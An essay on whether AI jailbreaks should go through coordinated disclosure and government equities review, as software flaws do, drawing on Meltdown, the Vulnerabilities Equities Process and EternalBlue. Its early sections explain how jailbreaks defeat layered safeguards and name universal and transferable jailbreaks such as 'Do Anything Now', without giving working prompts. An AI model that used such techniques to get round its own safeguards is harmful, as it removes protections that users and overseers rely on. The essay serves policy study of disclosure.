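# Should AI jailbreaks be disclosed and reviewed like software vulnerabilities?

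## Jailbreaks, software vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should block. Developers build those safeguards to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and other dangerous work, but people keep finding ways around them. Someone who finds a jailbreak has the same choice that people who find flaws in ordinary software have had for decades: publish it, keep quiet, or tell the company privately and give it time to act. Much of the software industry has settled on private reporting followed by publication, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD).

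Some proposals for handling jailbreaks would copy coordinated disclosure, and others would add a government procedure for deciding who is told about a jailbreak. Some critics think jailbreaks differ too much from software flaws for the comparison to be of much use. The debate became more urgent in June 2026, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Commerce Department responded with an export control order, and Anthropic cut off public access to the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

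### A flaw in code and a flaw in a model

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) keeps the standard public catalogue of software flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reproduces its definition of a vulnerability, which covers any problem in software, hardware or a service that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. This means an outsider can read what should be secret, alter what should stay fixed, or stop the component from working.

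Suppose a public library's website has a vulnerability that lets members see each other's loans. The address of each member's loans page ends in their membership number, and the programmer forgot to check who was asking for the page, so a curious member who changes the last digit sees a neighbour's loans. The mistake is in a particular stretch of code. Once the programmer adds the missing check, the trick fails on every copy of the software that has the correction.

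Suppose a school uses a mathematics tutor built on a language model, and the developer has trained the tutor to give hints and withhold finished answers. A pupil finds a phrase that makes the tutor write out the whole solution. This is a harmless jailbreak. The pupil used the text box as anyone would and did not exploit a coding error. The tutor's habit of withholding answers came from training examples, which did not cover the pupil's phrase. CNAS treats such gaps as a general property of machine learning. In its account, training can only approximate the boundary between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer, so some part of the boundary always remains open to attack.

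Cattell and colleagues note that a code flaw usually has clear steps for repair, whereas a model's developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Models also lack a sharp line between an exploited and an unexploited state, since the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell and colleagues therefore prefer the wider word "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, also uses the word, for conditions that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety or security of an AI system. The pupil's phrase is a flaw on both definitions, but it is less obviously a vulnerability in the CVE programme's sense. The tutor revealed no secret and kept running, so the only item on the programme's list that could have suffered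 is the tutor's integrity, and only on a broad reading of that word.

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a web page or a programming interface. The developer can therefore see the requests and change the safeguards for everyone at once. It can do neither with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

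A dangerous request to a hosted model may meet several safeguards. The developer can use access control to restrict the riskier abilities to customers whose identity it has verified. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, may block the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because the developer has trained it on examples of what to refuse (refusal training). Another classifier can check the outgoing answer or the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating the answer. The developer also monitors use by searching its records for signs of abuse, and can suspend an account.

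Early chatbots relied largely on refusal training, and CNAS calls them trivial to jailbreak. When developers add classifiers, an attacker has to defeat several systems with the same input. But a classifier strict enough to stop most attacks also blocks some innocent questions from ordinary users. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it released Fable 5 with deliberately cautious settings.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests on a given model, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. The best-known early universal jailbreak, which ChatGPT users called "Do Anything Now", worked for requests about hacking, weapons and sexual content. CNAS reports results from January 2026 in which more than 1,700 hours of attempts on Anthropic's defences produced narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

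A transferable jailbreak works on models from more than one developer. Transferability is separate from breadth, since a narrow jailbreak may work on five companies' models and a universal one on a single model. Terminology varies, and Longpre and colleagues use "universal" for flaws that affect many systems. Transferability matters for disclosure because it increases the number of companies that a finder would have to tell.

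### From private report to public identifier

The library member who saw the neighbour's loans would like the flaw fixed before it is made public. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that such cases generally go through discovery, reporting, validation, repair and public disclosure. He managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that had by then spent some thirty years helping people who find vulnerabilities and vendors deal with each other, in tens of thousands of cases.

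The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. A good report lets someone unfamiliar with the problem reproduce it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Its reports typically describe the likely damage, the affected versions and the steps that trigger the flaw, and include a proof of concept (a small program that demonstrates the flaw) where possible. A second engineer checks each report before OpenAI sends it.

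The vendor then reproduces the flaw to confirm it and judges how serious it is. A case can stall here if the vendor does not answer or the finder does not know whom to contact. CERT/CC exists partly for such cases. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is not severe enough or they lack the time. If they accept, they contact the vendor themselves and start planning for publication.

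Once a vulnerability is reported, the finder, vendor and coordinator keep the details under embargo while the vendor writes and tests a fix. However, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the centre to share a report before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk.

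When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it, and a public advisory describes the flaw and what users should install. CERT/CC publishes its own advisories as Vulnerability Notes. These credit the finder, unless the finder objects, and include the vendor's statement even when the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

The flaw also receives an identifier from the CVE programme, such as CVE-2017-5754. Many large vendors have authority to number flaws in their own products. CERT/CC assigns the number when no affected vendor has that authority, when a vendor declines to use it, or when several vendors share a flaw and it is unclear which should assign the number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then adds a standard name for the product, the type of weakness and a severity score. With these records, a hospital's technicians can quickly check whether they run the affected product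 and whether two advisories concern the same flaw. The system works less well for software that runs only on the vendor's computers, as most consumer AI models do. Cattell and colleagues note that users of such services cannot see which version they are using, that nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has corrected it, and that CVE numbers for hosted services are therefore rare.

### Deadlines

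Most of the argument about CVD has been about when the embargo should end, because an indefinite embargo suits slow vendors. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and sees no benefit in a shorter limit. It also doesn't think that waiting indefinitely would keep flaws secret, because in its experience finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC shortens the limit when a flaw is being actively exploited, and extends it when the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

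Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. (The team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older arrangement, while CERT/CC also applies the term to processes with deadlines.) Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's explanation of its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the flaws it reported. If so, secrecy protects users only for a limited time, and attackers may already be using a flaw while its fix is delayed.

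Before 2021, Google Project Zero published a flaw as soon as the vendor had patched it, or at day 90. It then began waiting 30 days after a timely fix, because users of complex corporate networks can need days or weeks to install an update, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion*. A vendor that promises a fix within two weeks of the deadline can get a 14-day extension, but the team still publishes by day 120. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven, with a three-day grace period, for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

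In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcements name the vendor, the product and the deadline but give no technical detail. Willis (2025) explained that phone makers, for example, may be slow to build a chip maker's finished fix into their own updates, and an early notice lets them know that one may be coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed reports made to Apple on 30 October with deadlines of 28 January 2027.

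Vendors mostly comply. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, when extensions became available, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3 per cent, with no patch available to users.

Those 60 are the difficult cases. Manion told the Senate that announcing a problem without supplying a defence helps the adversary. Google Project Zero argues that its reports usually describe only one flaw in a chain, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could manage without the report. That is fair for such flaws, but the team concedes that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. A working jailbreak prompt may need none, so the argument for publishing at the deadline even when there is no fix does not extend to jailbreaks without more support.

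When a vendor says it cannot or will not fix something, Project Zero stops treating the report as a vulnerability and immediately publishes it with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. This rule would matter if developers came to call some jailbreaks unfixable.

### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

All these deadlines are based on the belief that publicity, or the threat of it, makes vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known statistical test of this belief. It combines records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and fits a hazard model, a statistical method for analyzing the time until an event, in this case the release of a patch. The hazard is the chance that a vendor that has not yet released a patch will do so at a given moment.

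Disclosure raised that chance to nearly two and a half times its previous level. As an illustration, if a vendor had a steady 1 per cent chance of releasing the patch on any day, its users would wait 100 days on average, while at 2.5 per cent they would wait 40. Real chances are not steady. Open-source projects patched sooner than closed-source vendors, and vendors responded more readily to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. A second public data set gave consistent results.

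It is unclear how much of the effect is due to disclosure itself. Finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish, and how fast a vendor patches a flaw depends on its severity as well as on publicity. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the researchers' data, from 2001 to 2003, as a survival curve of how long published and unpublished flaws went without a patch, and contrasted it with the popular belief that publicity speeds vendors up. The curve does not adjust for severity, as the hazard model can, so it does not overturn the finding, but it does show that the answer depends on the adjustment.

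Project Zero's experience is consistent with the hazard model. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years of reports on the same product, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. However, the team had no comparison group and was reporting the success of its own policy. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that disclosure shortens the wait for a patch in ordinary software, but it concerns vendors who knew how to write the patch once they tried.

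### When many vendors share the flaw

Manion told the senators that coordinated vulnerability disclosure is "largely a solved problem" when it involves one finder and one vendor, but unsolved when it involves many vendors, for reasons illustrated by the case before the committee.

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Jann Horn of Project Zero showed that an attacker could use those traces to read memory that should be out of reach, including passwords and encryption keys. On a shared cloud computer, one customer's program might read another customer's data. The flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre, and they affected many processors from three competing companies, Intel, AMD and Arm.

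Horn reported the flaws to all three processor makers on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August. But the processor makers could not fix the flaws alone, because most fixes also required changes to operating systems. This brought in Microsoft, Apple and Google's own product teams, and then the large cloud providers. Arm told some of its customers within ten days. Google extended the deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to a letter from its parent company described in Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*. Meanwhile, other research teams independently found the same flaws and joined the embargo.

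The embargo lasted 216 days and ended six days early. Information began to surface in November 2017. The largest clue was the patches for Linux, an open-source operating system whose developers work in public. Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, quotes one observer who thought a patch looked like security work "being readied under pressure from a deadline". The technology news site The Register published the story on 2 January 2018, according to Communications of the ACM. Google released its findings the next day because, according to its *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), press reports and speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

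The early end caused problems. Intel's updates to its processors' internal code made some machines unstable, and a Windows update left some AMD computers unable to start. Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user take complete control of the computer, a more serious flaw than the one it fixed. Manion attributed these failures to the difficulty of the technology and, in some cases, to lack of time. Most of the flaws could not be fully fixed without new processors anyway. By July, researchers had published three more variants.

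CERT/CC learned of Meltdown and Spectre from the news. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* found from the companies' letters to Congress that none of them had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before 3 January. The companies defended the process as standard practice. Manion acknowledged that it had been reasonably successful, but thought the companies had put too much emphasis on preventing leaks and had let the people who defend critical infrastructure be taken by surprise.

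A flaw shared by many vendors needs a longer embargo because more repairs have to be synchronised, but the embargo is less likely to hold because more people know about the flaw. Manion concluded that cases involving many vendors need shorter embargoes that include more parties. CERT/CC had seen only a few leaks from organisations it had notified over thirty years, and found that acceptable. Google Project Zero, by contrast, does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. Manion also doubted that any single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-vendor case, and preferred the existing loose network of coordinators in several countries. Anyone proposing a central office for jailbreaks that work across models would need to address that doubt.

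### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

Embargoes came under a different strain in 2026. AI systems had become good at finding flaws in code, but people still had to check each report. In April Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source security, about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found that way, assuming that other people with the same tools could find it just as easily. He also worried that AI companies might train on what maintainers typed into their services while preparing a fix, and so reveal the flaw to others.

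Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered him the same day that leakage through training was not the main concern, because embargoes on flaws disclosed to these lists last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model. The risk of rediscovery depends on what the flaw cost to find. It is higher for a flaw that turns up when somebody feeds code to a small model on a desktop computer than for one that took a leading AI company tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dropping the embargo would not produce fixes any sooner, and it would turn every report into an emergency for maintainers who were already behind.

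Both men have a point, but their arguments support opposite changes to the disclosure deadline. It should be shorter if outsiders can rediscover a flaw within days, because a long embargo then protects nobody, but longer if reports arrive faster than maintainers can repair the code. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, the security writer Schneier (2026) drew attention to an article by Melissa Hathaway, which centres on the concern that AI models now find exploitable flaws at a speed and scale that repair does not match. Hathaway calls for coordinating patching on a large scale and investing in automated repair, which would ease the conflict by speeding up repairs.

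Companies whose AI systems find software flaws follow different disclosure policies. Google applies Project Zero's 90-day deadline to reports from Big Sleep, its AI-assisted project for finding flaws. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. The company normally waits for the vendor's consent to publish, but reserves the right to publish without it, for instance when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the vendor fails to act with reasonable diligence.

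### Telling a government

At the Senate hearing on Meltdown and Spectre, senators wanted to know why the companies had waited months to tell the government. Arm's chief marketing officer called the affair "a very, very unprecedented event" and expected prompter notice in future, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). But processors are sold worldwide, so vendors would have to decide which governments to tell early, and they had cited fairness as a reason for telling none. Manion suggested that a vendor might choose governments it trusted to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence.

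The second condition is there because a government's intelligence agencies can use a flaw to break into other people's computers for as long as the vendor does not know about it. The United States weighs that use against the benefit of a repair through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and any government procedure of this kind is an equities review. CVD covers when a finder tells whom, on the understanding that the public will normally hear in the end, whereas in an equities review a government decides whether to tell anyone at all about a flaw it knows of. When Intel and the others left CERT/CC off their list in 2017, they made a decision about CVD, and arguably a poor one. If an intelligence agency had found Meltdown first, the government would have had to decide whether to disclose it at all, and 90-day deadlines would have had no bearing on that decision.

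## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software vulnerability

The United States has had a government-wide procedure for this decision since February 2010. The first version, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), was classified. It covered flaws that the government or its contractors discovered, and flaws that companies or foreign allies disclosed to the government. The government did not release a redacted copy until 2015, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. By then Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, had conceded that agencies had not followed the process as fully as they should, and had revived it.

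On 15 November 2017, the Trump administration published *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), an unclassified charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has a demonstrable and overriding interest in using it. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the administration was responding to calls for openness that had grown after a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying.

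### From discovery to decision

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a brand of office router that lets an outsider read everything passing through it. American hospitals use the router, and so does a hostile state's foreign ministry.

A flaw enters the VEP if the government has newly discovered it and it is not yet publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it or information about it has appeared in public, so the analyst's flaw qualifies. The charter leaves out badly configured devices, products designed without security features, and misuse of features that a device already has. (The last exclusion might also cover many jailbreaks, since the pupil who got answers out of the mathematics tutor only typed in its text box.)

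The NSA submits the flaw to the VEP's executive secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat, which circulates the cases and keeps the records, is also part of the NSA. It has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and agree with the recommendation. An agency that disagrees has seven business days to reach agreement with the NSA and the secretariat. If they can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

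The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Ten bodies have seats: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The Defense delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and the Justice delegation includes the FBI. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that objects to the decision can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. An official from the council's staff runs the process.

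If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. The router's maker is then in much the same position as any vendor that receives a private report. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes known some other way.

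### What the board weighs

The charter's longest list of questions concerns defence. The board asks how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely attackers are to discover it, and whether the vendor would produce a patch that users would install. It then considers how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, military operations or criminal investigations, whether agencies have another way to get the same information, and whether disclosure would expose their methods. Two shorter entries cover the damage to relations with industry and foreign governments if others learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

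The hospitals' use of the router is a reason to disclose the flaw, while the foreign ministry's use is a reason to keep it secret. Much also depends on forecasts of whether the flaw will be patched and whether others will find it. If the vendor has gone out of business and will never release a patch, disclosure may only alert attackers. If a rival intelligence service is likely to find the flaw within months, the NSA gains little by keeping it secret, though estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The charter gives no weights or formula for these considerations, so two boards could apply it faithfully to the same router and reach different decisions.

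The board also has options between full disclosure to the vendor and none. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or give some organisations security advice that doesn't reveal the flaw.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who issued the charter, had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his defense of keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked."

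### Flaws the board never reviews

The board does not review every flaw. The charter exempts flaws when agreements with partners or sensitive operations restrict what the government may disclose, and the annex that defines these categories is classified. An agency holding such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many each agency has. Flaws that come from outside researchers or from the response to an attack also need no review if the government intends to disclose them quickly.

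A flaw can stay out of the process when an agency buys a way to exploit it without buying the technical details. The FBI paid an outside company for a way into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. In April 2016, it announced that it would not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details and so did not know enough about the flaw. The government gave Apple no information about how to repair it.

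A contract that forbids disclosure has the same effect, even if the agency fully understands the flaw. By signing, the agency can in effect rule out disclosure before anyone else has a say. Agencies have a practical reason to sign. A seller can charge several customers for a secret flaw but can't keep selling it once the software's vendor patches it, and an ally that shares a flaw in confidence may stop sharing if the US government passes it on.

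### How many flaws the government keeps

In October 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it kept secret for national security reasons. The figure covers only flaws in products made or used in the United States. It also doesn't show when the NSA disclosed each flaw, so one that it exploited for three years before reporting would count as disclosed.

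A percentage does not show how many flaws the government keeps. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, asked his audience at the 2016 Defcon hacker conference to guess the number. Most people raised their hands for hundreds and nobody did for dozens, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), but Healey thought dozens was about right. In a paper later that year, he estimated that the government added fewer than ten a year to its stockpile. He relied on public statements and interviews, and could not inspect the stockpile itself.

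In early 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first official count in a one-page report for the 2023 fiscal year. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP that year. It had considered 29 of them for the first time that year and had earlier decided to keep the other ten secret. The report did not include the number of flaws still secret.

If the 29 new disclosures were 91 per cent of that year's cases, the government would have kept about three flaws, which is in line with Healey's estimate. But this calculation applies an NSA percentage from 2015 to the whole government eight years later, and it leaves out every flaw that was exempt from the board's review. The ten older flaws are better evidence because they show that the government sometimes discloses flaws it had kept.

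### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the government kept secret was in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. It is not publicly known whether the review board ever considered the flaw.

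The Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. Once the NSA realised it had lost one of its tools, EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. NotPetya, a more destructive attack that also used EternalBlue to spread, followed on 27 June. A former White House official put its damage at more than $10 billion. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

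The VEP charter appeared six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to concern about the government hoarding exploits and losing tools that attackers then used. Henderson (2017) made the same connection in her headline, *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*.

The case supports disclosure, although victims already had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. Earlier disclosure would have given them years, but some would still not have updated, and some used versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. The harm came from the theft of a working exploit from the agency that built it, not from an outsider rediscovering the flaw. A board that considers only how likely others are to find a flaw will therefore underestimate the risk of keeping it secret. It also has to consider how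 well the government can guard its own tools.

### Disputes over the process

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity in Obama's White House, published the most influential proposal for reform in June 2016, through Harvard's Belfer Center. They supported the VEP but thought it depended too heavily on the goodwill of whoever held office, so they wanted the president to put it into an executive order. The PATCH Act, introduced days after WannaCry, would have gone further by creating a review board by law, with Homeland Security in the chair, but Congress did not pass it.

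The concern about goodwill proved reasonable in May 2018, when the White House abolished the job of cybersecurity coordinator, six months after the charter had put the coordinator in charge of the process. The charter allows for a successor, so the VEP could continue. Because the VEP is an executive policy, a president can revise it quickly when technology changes, but can also suspend it quickly and in secret. Congress has required annual reports on the process since December 2019, but has not specified who sits on the board or what it must decide.

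Those reports partly address a second complaint, about secrecy. The Open Technology Institute, which had long pressed for reform of what it called a highly secretive process, welcomed the charter's publication in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). The congressional intelligence committees now receive classified figures, including the number of flaws that the exceptions kept from review, while the public gets only the number disclosed. Officials have good reason to conceal which products they can break into, but publishing the annual number of flaws they withhold would probably not help an adversary much.

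Schwartz and Knake also wanted to forbid agencies from signing contracts that prevent disclosure, and to move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security. The government did neither. The NSA has more to lose from disclosure than almost any other agency, and as the secretariat it controls the records the other agencies rely on. But it votes only as part of the Defense delegation, and it has the expertise to explain the flaws, which it often found itself. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that even the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. Still, the other agencies would find it easier to trust records kept by a body with no operations to protect.

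Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, a former analyst at its British counterpart GCHQ, objected to the whole process. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), they argued that it damages intelligence work and does little for security. An agency that discloses a flaw loses more than that one tool, because once a patch reveals the flaw, targets can search their old records for signs of its use and uncover past operations and other tools used alongside it. They also argued that complex software contains so many flaws that removing a few dozen hardly slows an attacker, and that rival states do not disclose theirs in return.

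The first half of this argument is strong, and the charter accounts for it by making the possible exposure of methods a factor in the decision. The second half is weaker because it treats flaws as roughly interchangeable. EternalBlue worked on a very large share of the world's office computers and needed no mistake by the user, so removing it early would have mattered far more than removing an average flaw. The argument works better against reviewing every minor flaw than against reviewing the few that could do damage on that scale.

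### When AI finds thousands of flaws

The process works only if flaws arrive slowly enough for ten agencies to discuss them. Healey and Daniel, who ran the VEP under Obama, argued in September 2026 that AI will find too many flaws for this to continue. They think the United States must change how it decides which flaws to retain for offensive operations, and in their subtitle they call for "moving beyond" the present process.

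Healey had described the danger two months earlier in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026). He expects AI to bring back, at least for a while, incidents that widespread flaws cause by themselves, without a patient and deceptive intruder. His example is SQL Slammer, a worm that crippled internet traffic in January 2003. The investment bank where he was working cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. If he is right, leaving a flaw in common software unpatched becomes more dangerous, and the board has a stronger defensive reason to disclose it.

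Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using a restricted model to find and repair flaws in important software, gives some idea of the numbers. By early September 2026 it had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects, according to a September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. That is almost 60 times the number that the US government disclosed through the VEP in the 2023 fiscal year. The programme began in April and averaged roughly 460 disclosures a month. If federal agencies found flaws at that rate and disputed all of them, the board would face about 460 cases at each monthly meeting.

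Few of these flaws would need a full discussion, and the government could presumably clear most of them by disclosing routine flaws automatically. But disclosure alone does not make anyone safer, because the flaws still have to be patched. Project Glasswing knew of patches for only 421 of its 2,300 flaws, about 18 per cent. An agency could argue that, with such a backlog, one more report would sit unread, so it might as well use the flaw. It could also argue for disclosure, on the grounds that a rival will soon find any flaw the agency found easily with AI. The charter's questions cover both arguments, but its answers date from when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill.

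### Gold Eagle

The government's main institutional response so far is a clearinghouse, which takes in reports, checks them and passes them to everyone affected. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).

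The Treasury leads it, together with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Under the order, the NSA's director and the national cyber director also help set it up. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure join voluntarily. The Record reported that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the platform that receives the reports.

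Gold Eagle is meant to stop organisations from unknowingly duplicating each other's code scans, to confirm that reported flaws are real, and to decide which to fix first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how it fits with the existing system. Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates, and discloses the rest through VINCE, the platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. People reporting flaws in the traditional way still use VINCE directly, and victims of an attack still report it through separate channels.

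Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, and neither the order nor the announcement gives it a role in handling jailbreaks. The flaw in the hospitals' router would belong in Gold Eagle even if an AI model found it. But if someone had to jailbreak the model to make it search, the jailbreak falls outside the clearinghouse's stated job, even if the model's developer would find a report of it useful.

In its announcement, the White House (2026) promises faster patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Neither the announcement nor the executive order mentions the VEP or any other equities review. As *When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026) points out, this leaves a gap. When Gold Eagle receives a serious flaw that nobody else knows about, it is unclear who decides whether the vendor is told immediately or whether an intelligence, military or law-enforcement agency may delay the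 notice. The fact sheet CISA published in August did not settle the question.

The VEP charter only partly settles whether it applies to flaws that companies submit to a federal clearinghouse. It covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which would seem to include these submissions. Its exception for outside research applies only if the government means to disclose quickly, and it is uncertain whether the government would. Schlangen imagines a company submitting a flaw in a widely used network appliance to Gold Eagle on the same day that an independent researcher reports it elsewhere. The rules for the same flaw might then depend on where it was reported.

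Schlangen proposes that Congress require Gold Eagle to record the source of every confirmed, non-public flaw and to presume that the vendor should be told immediately. An agency that wanted a delay would have to refer the flaw to the VEP. This seems a modest demand, since Gold Eagle already sends its findings through CISA's disclosure platform and a written presumption would mostly confirm current practice. It would also reassure companies that the NSA's involvement in the clearinghouse does not mean the flaws they report will be used for spying. Because reporting is voluntary, companies without that assurance could withhold the reports the clearinghouse most needs.

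There are also doubts about whether Gold Eagle can do its job at all. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although they saw some value in helping organisations choose what to patch first. Before the launch, *Policy Pulse* (2026) asked whether a federal clearinghouse would complement existing disclosure arrangements or compete with them. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. That addresses duplication in principle, but maintainers still have the same number of flaws to repair.

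### Compulsory reporting in China and the European Union

American companies can choose whether to tell Gold Eagle about a flaw. China, by contrast, has required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them since 1 September 2021. The Chinese rules also restrict publishing flaws before they are fixed and prohibit giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

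China enforced its expectations within months. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source logging tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure recommend. In December, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

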